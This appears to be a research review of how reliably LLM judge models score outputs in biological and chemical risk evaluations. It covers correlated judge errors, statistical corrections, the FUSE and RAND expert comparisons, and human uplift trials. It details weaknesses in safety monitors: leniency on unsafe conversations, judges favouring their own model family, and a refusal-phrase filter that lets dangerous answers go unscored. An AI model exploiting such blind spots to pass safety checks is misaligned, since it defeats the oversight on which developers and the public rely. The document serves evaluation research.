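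In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that two tests are enough if researchers apply both to two populations with different base rates. There are six unknowns: a base rate for each population, and a sensitivity and a specificity for each test. Each population supplies three independent facts about how often the tests agree and disagree, and the resulting six facts are enough to solve for the unknowns. Each test must have the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations.

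Both methods assume that graders make their mistakes independently. If one of two judges misses a harmful output, the other must be no more likely than usual to miss it too.

Suppose two judges each give the wrong yes-or-no verdict 20 per cent of the time, on harmful and harmless outputs alike. If their mistakes are independent, they agree whenever both are right (0.8 × 0.8) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2), which is 68 per cent of the time. Under these assumptions, a researcher who knows only the agreement rate can work out the 20 per cent error rate, provided the judges do better than chance.

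The more mistakes the two judges share, the more accurate this calculation makes them appear. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree 100 per cent of the time and the estimated error rate is zero. If the correlation between their errors is 0.39, they agree about 81 per cent of the time and the estimate is 11 per cent, a little over half the true rate.

Shared mistakes also weaken majority voting. With three independent judges, each wrong 20 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong when exactly two are wrong or all three are:

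3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 10.4 per cent

If three judges are each wrong 20 per cent of the time and always make the same mistakes, their majority vote is also wrong 20 per cent of the time, so adding the second and third judges does not improve accuracy.

### How often judge models make the same mistakes

Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

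Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that also uses the probabilities a model gives to each answer. Both papers tested models that are now old, but if the trend has continued, newer judge models would share more mistakes.

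Two papers from 2026 put the overlap in terms of how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number of judges = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average error correlation)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judge models, which makes the panel worth 2.18 independent judges. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth at most about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. All nine were right on 290, so of the 341 items that the judges got either all right or all wrong, they were all wrong on 15 per cent.

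*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found less overlap among ten judge models, but they were still equivalent to only 3.51 independent ones. Varying the model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not remove the shared errors. A panel of models from three companies is therefore likely to give a developer some benefit, but much less than three independent judges would.

None of these measurements involved weapons assistance or long-horizon manipulation. The overlap could well be greater for specialist technical advice, because a fact that few people have written down is likely to be missing from every judge model's training data.

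Judges can also make the same mistakes as the model they are judging. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong. They recommend measuring error rates against true answers for each pair of judge and target model, which is another reason not to reuse an old calibration.

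Goel and colleagues had nine judge models decide, from their own knowledge, whether other models' written answers were correct. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71 per cent of the answers from a much smaller model in its own family and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller model was right 41 per cent of the time and Llama 51 per cent. Judges also favoured similar models from other families, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

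Statisticians have extended the older methods to allow for correlated errors. These extensions add unknowns, and estimating them requires more graders, further assumptions or some true labels.

When two judges give opposite yes-or-no verdicts on an output, exactly one of them is wrong, even if the correct verdict is unknown. If they disagree on 10 per cent of outputs, their error rates must average at least 5 per cent. Comparing judges can therefore prove that at least one of them is unreliable, but even complete agreement cannot prove that they are accurate, because they might make the same mistakes.

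### Combining a few expert labels with many automated scores

If some true labels are necessary, developers will want to get as much as possible from each one. Prediction-powered inference is a way to do this. Experts label a small random sample of the target model's outputs, the judge model scores those outputs and many more, and the sample shows how far the judge's average is off:

estimate = judge's average on the large set + average of (expert's label − judge's score) on the small set

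Expert labels on a random sample of 500 outputs can correct the estimate from the evaluator that flags 6.6 per cent of outputs. The experts might find 10 harmful outputs in the sample, or 2 per cent, while the evaluator flags 33, or 6.6 per cent. The evaluator's rate in the sample is then 4.6 points above the experts', so the corrected estimate for all outputs is 6.6 − 4.6, or 2 per cent. Unlike the Rogan-Gladen correction, this method needs no separate figures for sensitivity and specificity. The labelled outputs come from the model being tested, so the method also doesn't rely on calibration from another model.

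In this example, though, adding the judge's scores in the way just described makes the estimate less precise. The standard error is about 0.6 percentage points with 500 expert labels alone, and it rises to about 1.0 with the judge's scores because the judge's many false alarms make the correction noisy. An improved version of the method gives the scores only as much weight as is useful, here about a quarter, and brings the standard error slightly below 0.6. At best, this makes the estimate from 500 expert labels as precise as one from about 630 expert labels alone.

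Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that the gain will often be small. The most that a judge can multiply the value of expert labels is:

maximum gain = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. A judge with a correlation of 0.5 can make 300 labels worth at most 400, even if it scores a billion outputs.

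Their main result is that the maximum gain is a factor of two whenever:

0.5 ≤ judge's agreement with the truth ≤ target model's average true score

The result applies under these conditions:

- The true score and the judge's score are both yes or no, counted as 1 or 0.
- The expert-labelled outputs are independent random draws from the same population as the rest.
- The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions.
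- The method uses only the scores, and doesn't use the prompts to predict where the judge will go wrong.
- Neither the target's average score nor the judge's accuracy on either kind of output is exactly 0 or 1.

Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for judges that give probabilities or other graded scores, but their proof covers only prediction-powered inference, not every unbiased method.

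Suppose a target model answers 80 per cent of questions about bicycle repair correctly, and a judge model grades those answers correctly 80 per cent of the time. The condition holds because the two figures are equal. If the evaluation needs 400 expert labels without the judge, it still needs at least 200 with it. A judge that made half as many mistakes as the target could cut the number to 100 at best, because the maximum factor by which prediction-powered inference can reduce the labels needed rises from two to four.

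The limit therefore matters most for the newest models, which are likely to be at least as capable as any available judge. It matters less when an answer is much easier to check than to produce, as with a sudoku, because the judge can then be more accurate than the target. Dorner and colleagues note that developers may do better if they use a specialised judge, evaluate a weaker model or choose samples more carefully than at random. In their experiments with yes-or-no scores, the possible gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading judge models of the time graded a far weaker model.

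Under this condition, the limit can apply to tests for rare harms regardless of which model is more skilled. In a safety test, the target's average true score is the share of its outputs that are safe. In the running example, that share is 98 per cent and the evaluator agrees with the truth on 94.8 per cent of outputs, so the limit applies. To escape it, the evaluator would have to agree with the truth more often than a rule that calls every output safe. With its sensitivity still at 0.85, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to below about 1.7 per cent.

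High agreement is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator can identify harmful outputs. An evaluator that flagged 2 per cent of outputs at random would agree with the truth about 96 per cent of the time, more than the evaluator in the example, and its average flag rate would be exactly right. Its flags would contain no information about which outputs were harmful, so adding its scores to the experts' labels would gain nothing.

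High agreement also doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. Dorner and colleagues consider a judge whose yes-or-no answers serve as the answer key for models better than itself. If each model gets right everything the judge gets right, the models can differ only on questions the judge gets wrong. The key marks correct answers to those questions as errors, so the most accurate model gets the lowest score.

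### When experts can reasonably disagree

The methods so far assume that each output has one true label, even if nobody knows it, but this may not hold for some questions. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, studied cases in which a rater could defend more than one answer. The final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, calls this rating indeterminacy.

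Raters can give different answers because they interpret the question differently or because one of them wasn't paying attention. They can also differ because the form allows only one answer, so a rater who thinks "yes" and "no" are both reasonable still has to tick one. People and judge models may differ in which one they tend to tick.

Suppose ten psychologists read a conversation in which a chatbot keeps mentioning that a user's sister hasn't called. Two think the chatbot is clearly manipulative, and four think it clearly isn't. The other four could defend either answer. If they have to choose, they say "no" because they don't like to make an accusation without firm evidence. The vote is 2 to 8, and the conversation counts as harmless. But if the psychologists could tick every answer they found reasonable, six would tick "manipulative".

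One judge model might find the conversation just as ambiguous but say "yes" because it tends to do so in doubtful cases, while another might miss the pattern entirely and say "no". A developer who chose between them by their agreement with the majority would pick the second, which is the worse judge, because its answer matches the majority's "no".

Guerdan and colleagues found that this can happen with real data. They had five commercial language models rate online comments for toxicity. The judge chosen by the usual agreement measures performed up to 34 per cent worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. They suggest letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are defensible.

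The base rate also depends on how the developer counts ambiguous conversations. If 2 per cent of conversations are clearly manipulative and another 5 per cent are ambiguous, the rate of manipulation could be anything from 2 to 7 per cent. More labels would measure the two groups more precisely but wouldn't settle which figure to report. Prediction-powered inference has the same limitation, since it corrects the judge's average towards the experts' labels.

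For weapons assistance, this problem is less serious when the question is whether a set of instructions would work than when it is whether the help is "material". Two specialists could agree on every technical detail of a plan and still disagree about whether the help was material, unless someone had set the threshold in advance.

### What a perfect record can prove

Even if experts agree on which outputs are harmful and the evaluator catches every one they give it, its true miss rate may be above zero, because it could have caught them all by chance.

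If the evaluator misses a share *m* of harmful items, its chance of catching all *n* items in a random sample is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The upper limit with 95 per cent confidence is the miss rate at which a perfect record would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *m*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small values of *m*, ln(1 − *m*) is close to −*m*, so:

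*m* ≈ 3 / *n*

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a judge that misses none of 50 harmful items could still have a true miss rate as high as 6 per cent. Bringing that upper limit down to 1 per cent takes 300 items without a miss, and a single miss in the 300 would raise it to about 1.6 per cent.

Only harmful items count towards *n*. When the AI Security Institute rechecks a judge model with 50 expert grades, perhaps only 10 of the plans are truly workable. If the judge model passed all 10, it could still be failing as many as 26 per cent of workable plans. (The exact formula gives 26 per cent, while the rule of three gives 30, because the approximation is poor for small samples.)

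If 2 per cent of outputs are harmful, experts would have to read about 15,000 random outputs to find 300 harmful ones. A developer could write harmful examples instead, but the limit would then apply only to examples of that kind. The items also have to be independent. If the 300 items are 30 requests each reworded ten ways, the evaluator may catch or miss all ten versions of a request together. The sample could then be little more informative than one of 30 items, with a limit near 10 per cent.

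The calculation also can't include harms that the experts failed to recognise. If neither the experts nor the judge model noticed that a plan would work, the plan would never enter the sample of harmful items, and the judge's miss would not be counted.

### The AI Security Institute's model of graders

So far, the calculations have used one or two figures to describe a judge. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose a way to measure several kinds of bias at once. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, treat each score as the sum of separate influences:

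underlying score = overall average + effect of the grader + effect of the target model + effect of the item

The underlying score lies on a continuous scale that nobody observes directly. The statistical model divides this scale at cut points to produce the scores from 1 to 10 that graders give. It estimates the cut points from the data, so the step from 5 to 6 can differ in size from the step from 9 to 10.

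The method is Bayesian, so it begins with a broad range of plausible values for each influence and narrows the range as scores come in. It might show that a judge model is probably more lenient than the experts, and give a range for the difference. If that whole range is very close to zero, the researcher can treat the judge and the experts as equally lenient on average.

Researchers can add further terms. A term for each combination of grader and target model can show whether a judge favours models from its own family. A term for each combination of grader and item shows whether graders disagree mainly on particular questions. A term for length shows whether longer answers raise a judge's marks more than an expert's. When there are several experts and several judge models, the method can treat them as two groups, so that estimates for graders who have scored only a few items also use data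 from the rest of their group.

The approach can also explain low agreement. In one example, the graders' agreement was worse than chance. When Dubois and colleagues adjusted for each grader's average leniency or strictness, agreement rose substantially. The graders had mostly judged the answers similarly but used different parts of the scale. A developer could correct for that, whereas fixing random disagreement would require a better rubric or a better judge.

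All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data. They therefore show that the method can detect biases the researchers put in the data, but not how large the biases of real judge models are or how many expert labels a dangerous-capability evaluation would need.

The method also uses human scores as the reference, so it can't detect errors that a judge model shares with the experts. Without human scores, it could show that one judge model scores plans two points higher than another, but not whether the first is too lenient or the second too strict. Experts also have to score some of a new target model's outputs to find out how a judge treats that model.

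Correcting a judge's bias without true answers to check against can make the judge worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a method for removing a judge's preference for longer answers. The method helped on a set of answers where people's own judgements didn't favour length. On a set of machine-written summaries, where people tended to rate longer ones higher, it lowered the judge's success rate at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. The extra detail in a long weapons plan might be padding, or it might be what a beginner needs to succeed. A developer can't tell which from the judge's scores, so an expert has to read some of the plans.

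## How automated scores compare with expert scores in biology and chemistry

A few research groups have had specialists and judge models grade the same answers about biology or chemistry. In the most detailed comparison, the judge model ranked the answers roughly as the experts did, but its scores were much too high, and the size of the error depended on how dangerous the answer was. All the comparisons are small, and most of their judge models are now old.

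### Three experts and one judge model

The most detailed comparison is part of FUSE, a framework that Jin and colleagues used to score twelve commercial models on chemical and biological risk. Their judge model gave two kinds of score, each out of 100:

- The *defence* score is for a conversation of five rounds, in which an automated agent puts more and more pressure on the target model to help with something dangerous. A high score means the target model held firm.
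- The *harm* score is for a single answer from a target model that has agreed to help. A high score means the answer is complete and practical, relies on things that are easy to get, and adds to what is already public.

Three specialists in chemical and biological safety independently scored 50 conversations and 50 answers that the judge model had also scored. They didn't know which model had produced each one or what score the judge model had given it.

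| | Defence (high = safer) | Harm (high = more dangerous) |
|---|---|---|
| Each expert's average score | 62.9, 62.1, 51.2 | 46.1, 43.7, 36.3 |
| Judge model's average score | 82.5 | 60.4 |
| Offset (judge model minus experts) | +23.8 | +18.4 |
| Intraclass correlation among the experts | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Intraclass correlation, judge model and experts | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Rank correlation, judge model and experts | 0.78 | 0.63 |
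| 95% interval for the rank correlation | 0.62 to 0.88 | 0.38 to 0.79 |

The experts agreed closely with one another, although one was about 10 points stricter than the other two. The judge model's average scores were higher than any expert's, by nearly 20 points on defence and 14 points on harm.

The judge model scored higher than the experts on both scales, but a higher defence score means a safer conversation and a higher harm score means a more dangerous answer. It therefore overstated how safe the conversations were and how dangerous the answers were. If a regulator required an average defence score of at least 70, the conversations in this sample would fail by the experts' scores (58.7) and pass by the judge model's (82.5). If the regulator also set a limit of 50 on harm, the answers would pass by the experts' scores (42.0) and fail by the judge model's (60.4).

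Disagreement among the experts can't explain the weak correlation on harm. Averaging three experts cancels out much of their individual variation, and a standard formula gives the reliability of the average:

reliability of the average = (3 × 0.853) / (1 + 2 × 0.853) ≈ 0.95

A judge that perfectly tracked what the experts' scores had in common would correlate with their average at about √0.95, or 0.97. The judge model's correlation was 0.63. The formula behind the 0.97 is for ordinary correlations, so it is only a rough guide to rank correlations.

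Individual scores were even less reliable. About 95 per cent of the judge model's scores should fall between 28 points below and 75 points above the experts' scores for conversations, and between 14 points below and 50 points above for answers. A single defence score of 80 from this judge model is therefore a very poor guide to the score the experts would have given.

### The offset depends on severity

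Subtracting a constant corrected the scores of the tomato plans, but it would not work here. Jin and colleagues grouped the items by the verdict that most of the experts had given and found very different offsets in each group:

| Experts' majority verdict | Median offset, defence | Median offset, harm |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | +3.5 | +31.7 |
| Borderline | +33.2 | +25.5 |
| Unsafe | +46.0 | +2.3 |

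The judge model's scores for conversations were close to the experts' when the experts thought the target model had behaved safely. When the experts thought it had behaved unsafely, the judge model typically rated it 46 points safer than they did. Its harm scores were close to the experts' for the most dangerous answers but about 32 points too high for harmless ones.

Jin and colleagues describe these as failures in opposite directions, but in both cases the judge model gave a much higher score to something that deserved a low one. It overrated the defence in unsafe conversations and the harm in harmless answers. Its scores therefore differ less between good and bad items than the experts' scores do. Part of the reason may be that the scale stops at 100, which leaves little room to overrate items the experts already scored near the top.

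Subtracting the average offset would make some scores more accurate and others less accurate. Taking 23.8 points off every defence score would still leave a typical unsafe conversation about 22 points too high and would make a typical safe one about 20 points too low. Taking 18.4 points off every harm score would be worse, because the most dangerous answers, whose scores were already nearly right, would end up about 16 points too low.

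Jin and colleagues fitted a more flexible correction to the experts' harm scores. It keeps the automated scores in order but changes some more than others. It lowered the twelve models' average harm scores from 69–78 to about 52–56, roughly halving the differences between models. The corrected scores are probably closer to what the experts would have given, but the correction relies on only 50 answers.

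The judge model also gave each conversation a verdict of safe, borderline or unsafe, separately from its points. It labelled eight conversations unsafe but scored them an average of 40 points higher than the experts did. In one published example, a target model refused at first but complied fully by the fifth round. The judge model labelled that conversation unsafe but gave it 54 points out of 100. Its verdicts agreed moderately with the experts' (kappa 0.52, compared with 0.71 among the experts). The verdict might be more useful than the points for screening, though it would still miss conversations that the experts considered unsafe.

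### Agreement between judge models

Jin and colleagues also had judge models from five other families regrade 90 of the conversations and 360 of the answers. These models' rank correlations with the original judge model were between 0.64 and 0.85 on defence and between 0.42 and 0.58 on harm.

The researchers explain this by arguing that rating an answer's usability is more subjective than detecting a refusal, and depends more on which judge model grades which target model. Subjectivity is unlikely to be the whole reason, because the three experts agreed almost as closely on harm as on defence. The judge models may also lack some of the experts' knowledge.

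The choice of items probably contributed too. The original judge model had rated equal numbers of the 90 conversations safe, borderline and unsafe, and a wide spread of scores tends to raise a correlation. The 360 answers all came from target models that had agreed to help, so they were probably more alike.

Agreement between judge models was a poor guide to agreement with the experts. On defence, the original judge model's scores correlated slightly more closely with those of four of the five other judge models than with the experts' scores. A developer who saw only the correlations between judge models might have concluded that the defence scores were sound, although they were 24 points too high. On harm, the original judge model's scores correlated more closely with the experts' scores (0.63) than with those of any other judge model (0.58 at most). The comparison isn't exact, because the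 samples were different and averaging three experts' scores reduces noise, but it is consistent with judge models sharing mistakes on defence that the experts didn't make.

### A bias linked to the target model

The original judge model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, gave answers from GPT models harm scores 7.9 points higher than the other five judge models did on average. For answers from other model families, the difference was 1.4 to 2.6 points. Relative to those families, GPT-4o mini therefore rated GPT models about 5 to 6.5 points more harmful than the other judge models did.

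This could be favouritism even though a high harm score is bad, because answers score higher on the harm rubric when they are complete and practical. If GPT-4o mini rated its own family's writing as fuller or clearer, its harm scores for that family would rise. The other judge models may also have underrated the GPT answers. Expert scores could settle this, but 50 answers spread over twelve models is only about four per model.

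A bias of 5 or 6 points matters a good deal because the twelve models' average harm scores were all within 8.6 points of one another. The harm ranking had a correlation of 0.78 with the ranking from the other five judge models. On defence, where the models' averages were up to 39 points apart, the correlation was 0.99. Jin and colleagues use their scores only to rank models, which is much better justified for defence than for harm. They recommend reading small differences in harm alongside the other judge models' scores.

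### Rules that the experts didn't check

An automated evaluator includes rules as well as a judge model, and some of the rules in FUSE affected scores as much as the judge model's errors did. The evaluator counted an empty reply as a refusal and gave it nearly full marks. Claude Opus 4 returned nothing in 68 per cent of its turns, probably because a filter on Anthropic's servers had removed the replies. Its defence score was 89.9 overall but 72.8 in conversations with at least one visible reply.

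Counting a lack of response as a refusal makes sense when measuring what a user of that service would receive, but it is misleading as a measure of the model's own behavior because a company can change or remove a filter without changing the model.

The judge model scored an answer for harm only if the answer passed a simple filter, which searched the first 500 characters for phrases that signal a refusal. If the filter found one, the evaluator counted the whole answer as a refusal, even if the target model went on to help. The experts graded only answers that the judge model had scored, so their grades couldn't show whether the filter had removed any dangerous answers.

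### Experts agreed least about novelty

One of the four parts of the harm score is "innovation", which measures how far an answer goes beyond what is publicly documented. It is the part closest to uplift, and the experts agreed on it least. Their average scores were 4.4, 4.1 and 9.8 out of 25. They ranked the answers similarly but disagreed about how novel they were.

The judge model gave higher marks than any of the experts. Its average innovation score across the full set of answers ranged from 11.7 to 14.4, depending on the target model. The experts graded a much smaller sample, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a gap in this direction would be expected if the judge lacked information about how much specialists have already published. It could then rate an answer as original when the answer only repeats a textbook.

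### How much a better judge model helps

GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and developers now have much stronger ones. Jin and colleagues didn't compare any other judge model with their experts, so the offsets they found don't show how a current frontier model would perform as a judge.

Dev and colleagues provide some evidence on this by testing GPT-4o mini alongside larger models on two biology tasks. BioTAQ has 48 written answers about laboratory techniques, each graded by three biologists with doctorates. TwistDNA has 70 attempts by AI agents to use a biotechnology supplier's ordering software, each graded by one such biologist. The next table gives the average gap between the judge model's score and the experts', as a percentage of the scale. In the "single rubric" columns, the judge model graded each answer or attempt in one go. In the "item by item" columns, it checked each requirement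 separately and the evaluator added up the results.

| Judge model | BioTAQ, single rubric | BioTAQ, item by item | TwistDNA, single rubric | TwistDNA, item by item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0 | 14.4 | 3.8 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 13.1 | 14.6 | 4.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2 | 13.6 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5 | 14.8 | 10.5 | 13.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3 | 15.5 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| People without biology training | 18.7 | – | – | – |

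With a single rubric, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 as the judge cut the error by about a third on BioTAQ and by nearly two-thirds on TwistDNA. The BioTAQ result is uncertain because it is based on only 48 answers, and the 95 per cent intervals for the two models overlap. Still, a stronger judge would probably have done better in FUSE too.

GPT-4o mini's weakness may not explain all of the error in FUSE. An average gap can't be smaller than the offset, so the gap in FUSE was at least 18.4 per cent of the scale on harm and at least 23.8 per cent on defence. GPT-4o mini's gaps on the RAND biology tasks were 17.5 and 10.5 per cent. The rubrics and scales differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the conversations in FUSE were harder to grade.

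### What RAND's comparison of grading methods shows

Dev and colleagues' headline result is that a single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points. The baseline evaluators also used single rubrics but had weaker judge models, so this result doesn't show that a simple rubric is better than a complicated one. The 9-point gain was on TwistDNA, where the baseline was GPT-4.1 nano, a smaller version of GPT-4.1. The gains of 21 to 25 points were on HarmBench, a set of responses to harmful requests, where the baseline was Prometheus, an older model trained specifically for grading. Dev and colleagues think Prometheus did badly mainly because it was built on an older and weaker model.

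The effect of the grading method is clearer when the judge model stays the same. Dev and colleagues tried four alternatives to the single rubric:

- checking a list of items one at a time
- splitting the rubric into a hierarchy of smaller criteria, each with its own weight
- asking a language model to rewrite the rubric in more detail
- using software to search automatically for a better prompt

Splitting the rubric into smaller criteria made the error 1.7 to 2.9 times as large on HarmBench and slightly larger on student essays. The researchers didn't try this on the biology tasks. Rewriting the rubric raised GPT-4.1's error on HarmBench from about 10 to 44 per cent of the scale. The item-by-item method was the only alternative that showed some promise in biology. On BioTAQ, it reduced the error of the three weakest judge models, perhaps because they had trouble applying a long list of requirements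 at once, but it didn't help the stronger models. On TwistDNA, it made every judge model less accurate. Many of these differences in biology are small enough to be due to chance.

The automatic search for a better prompt failed, and GPT-4.1's error on TwistDNA rose from 3.8 to 18.8 per cent. The search needed graded examples, and because expert grades are scarce, the researchers had one language model write new answers and another grade them. An expert then reviewed the grades and corrected any mistakes. Dev and colleagues suggest that the artificial answers were unlike the real ones, so the search found a prompt that suited the artificial answers instead. A developer who is short of expert grades for weapons-related answers might be tempted to do the same, and this result suggests that it could make the evaluator worse.

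The people who graded the BioTAQ answers for comparison with the judge models were three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology, not experts. They used the same rubric as the models. Their average error was 18.7 per cent of the scale, and GPT-4.1's was 12.0 per cent. After the researchers allowed for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1's advantage was only 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The assistants probably did this well because the experts had put much of the necessary knowledge into the rubric.

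The study therefore gives some support for using a judge model instead of untrained people, at less than a thousandth of the cost by Dev and colleagues' estimate. It doesn't show that a judge model can replace a biologist. To test that, the researchers would have had to measure how much one biologist's grades typically differ from the others' and compare the judge model's error with that difference.

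All 48 BioTAQ answers came from Mistral-7B, a small model whose mistakes are probably much easier to spot than those of a frontier model, so judge models may make larger errors when scoring current models. Dev and colleagues also suspect that a few of the expert labels are wrong and some questions are ambiguous, so some of the remaining error may come from the benchmark and not the judge models. They recommend checking any new evaluator against domain experts before using it.

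### Checks with fewer published details

Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) made a stronger claim in an earlier RAND report, *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*. They had language models write instructions for common laboratory techniques and used an automated evaluator to score them. They concluded from preliminary work that the evaluator had reached "parity with human experts" when both used the same rubrics, but said that a firm conclusion would require a more rigorous study of its accuracy. They also planned to fix weaknesses in their rubrics, including the order of the steps and the clarity of the criteria.

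Parity should mean that the judge model differs from an expert no more than the experts differ from one another. GPT-4o mini fell far short of this standard in FUSE. Its intraclass correlation with the experts was about 0.5, while the experts' correlation with one another was at least 0.85. Dev and colleagues credit the BioTAQ questions to Persaud and colleagues, but they compared judge models only with untrained people, so their results don't show whether the claim of parity is correct.

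For the UK AI Security Institute's long-form tasks, Pencharz and colleagues report that automated scores correlated strongly with experts' grades after several rounds of changes to the rubric and grading prompt. In the petunia test, however, the experts lowered the scores of more than 70 per cent of the passing plans they checked. These results are compatible because a judge model can rank plans correctly and still score them too high.

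Because the Institute's main score stops at the first requirement a plan fails, a little leniency can cause a large error. Suppose a plan lacks something that level 3 requires but meets every other requirement up to level 8. A strict grader gives it 2, but a grader who overlooks the gap gives it 8, well above the pass mark of 5. The Institute takes the median of ten gradings, which removes chance variation but won't help if the judge model overlooks the same gap most of the time.

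The expert check covered only five plans per task, which is a very small sample, and a plan that lost a point or two might still have passed. Pencharz and colleagues based the pass mark on the opinions of a few experts and say a larger group would have been better. Their test dates from 2024, so the exact rate of downgrading is unlikely to apply to a newer judge model.

OpenAI's more recent benchmark is much larger, but it offers less evidence about its evaluator. *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, contains 750 research tasks in the life sciences, with rubrics that total 19,020 criteria. A separate group of 453 expert reviewers assessed the tasks, and nearly all agreed they were realistic and useful. That is good evidence about the tasks, but the reviewers didn't check whether the automated grades were right.

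Liu and colleagues describe a smaller check of the grades, in which independent experts scored a selection of the responses using the same rubrics. They list the right measures, including correlation, average error and agreement on which responses passed. But the preprint gives no figures for any of them and doesn't name the judge model.

Those figures would matter for interpreting the results. A response passes if it earns at least 70 per cent of the available points. If the judge model were as lenient as the one in FUSE was on harm, a response that deserved 52 per cent would pass. Small biases could also change the ranking. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 51.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 51.5, so a family bias of half a percentage point would be enough to reverse their order. OpenAI's specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, scored highest at 57.6 per cent, and only a larger bias could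 explain its lead.

### Results vary between fields

Judge models sometimes come close to matching an expert, as in *SecRespond*'s tests on computer break-ins. But Dev and colleagues cite Szymanski and colleagues (2025) as evidence that judge models' scores have correlated poorly with expert judgements in specialised domains.

Some of this variation probably arises because some answers are easier to check than others. Pencharz and colleagues contrast their biology tasks with a common computer security test in which the target model must find a hidden string of characters. Anyone can check whether the model found the string, but there is no such simple check for a biology experiment plan.

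A good result in one field is therefore weak evidence about another. It may not carry over to a new task in the same field, because each task needs its own rubric. Newer judge models should reduce some of these errors, but the figures in FUSE and the RAND reports can't show by how much.

### What agreement with experts can establish

If a judge model and a group of experts give nearly the same scores to a random sample of answers, a developer has good reason to use the judge model for more answers of the same kind. The developer would also need to know that the scores are close for dangerous and harmless answers separately, and for each family of target model. In FUSE, a single correlation would not have shown the 46-point error on unsafe conversations or the bias linked to GPT models.

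Agreement between the judge model and the experts can't show that the experts are right. In most of these studies, both used the same rubric, so both could miss the same fault, as with the cider rubric that omitted any mention of preservatives.

Experts would be more likely to notice such a mistake if they also gave their own opinion, without the rubric, on whether the plan would work. If that opinion differed from their rubric grade, it would suggest a fault in the rubric, whereas a difference between their rubric grade and the judge model's would suggest that one of them had misapplied it.

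When the scores differ, the experts aren't always right. They can be too strict, as may have happened with the petunia plans, or use a scale differently. The strictest expert in FUSE scored in steps of five and never used the top of the harm scale. When Jin and colleagues stretched that expert's harm scores to cover the full range, the judge model's offset fell from 18.4 to 15.4 points. About a sixth of the apparent error on harm therefore depended on how one person used the scale.

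Even a perfect expert's scores would describe only the text. Finding out whether a beginner could use it requires trials with people.

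## What trials with human participants show about scoring text alone

Researchers have run two kinds of trial with people. In the more common kind, participants write plans or answer questions, some with a model and some with only the internet, and graders score their work. In the other kind, participants work in a laboratory and researchers check whether their experiments succeed. Models have often greatly improved people's written work, but the measured gains in the laboratory have been small or too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

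Automated evaluators score only text, so this gap affects how much their scores mean. Even in the written trials, high ratings for the text have poorly predicted whether the model made a difference.

### A trial across four domains

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest written trials. Researchers at Amazon and Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, tested an unreleased model in all four CBRN domains. For the chemical, biological and radiological domains, they recruited people who had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a relevant degree. They reasoned that people with no training couldn't act on the model's guidance and that people with much more training wouldn't need it. The nuclear domain had no minimum coursework requirement.

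The participants worked in three groups:

- Group A planned for a day with only the internet, then came back for a second day to revise their plans with the model.
- Group B planned for one day with only the internet.
- Group C planned for one day with the model.

This design measures two kinds of uplift. *Generative* uplift is the gain from having the model while writing a plan from scratch, estimated by comparing Group C's plans with the first-day plans of Groups A and B. *Revisionist* uplift is the gain from using the model to improve an existing plan, estimated by comparing Group A's second-day plans with its first-day plans.

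Sixty-seven experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model. Two technical specialists and two specialists in how attackers operate scored each plan, and another expert joined them when their scores were far apart.

The sample size is slightly unclear because the paper reports 527 "red teams" in one place and 527 participants in another, while its group sizes add up to 531. Based on those group sizes, 178 participants or teams in Group A wrote two versions of a plan, so the experts had about 709 plans to grade. Half of the plans were written or revised with the model.

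Gupta and colleagues defined material uplift in advance as a gain on at least one measure of plan quality that was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and was at least 10 per cent of the scale, or 1 point on a scale from 0 to 10. Both conditions had to hold for generative and revisionist uplift alike.

This rule is strict because a model that helped people write plans from scratch but added little to existing plans would fail it, even though the help would be real. In at least one domain, the two kinds of uplift had significant effects in opposite directions, so averaging them would have hidden both.

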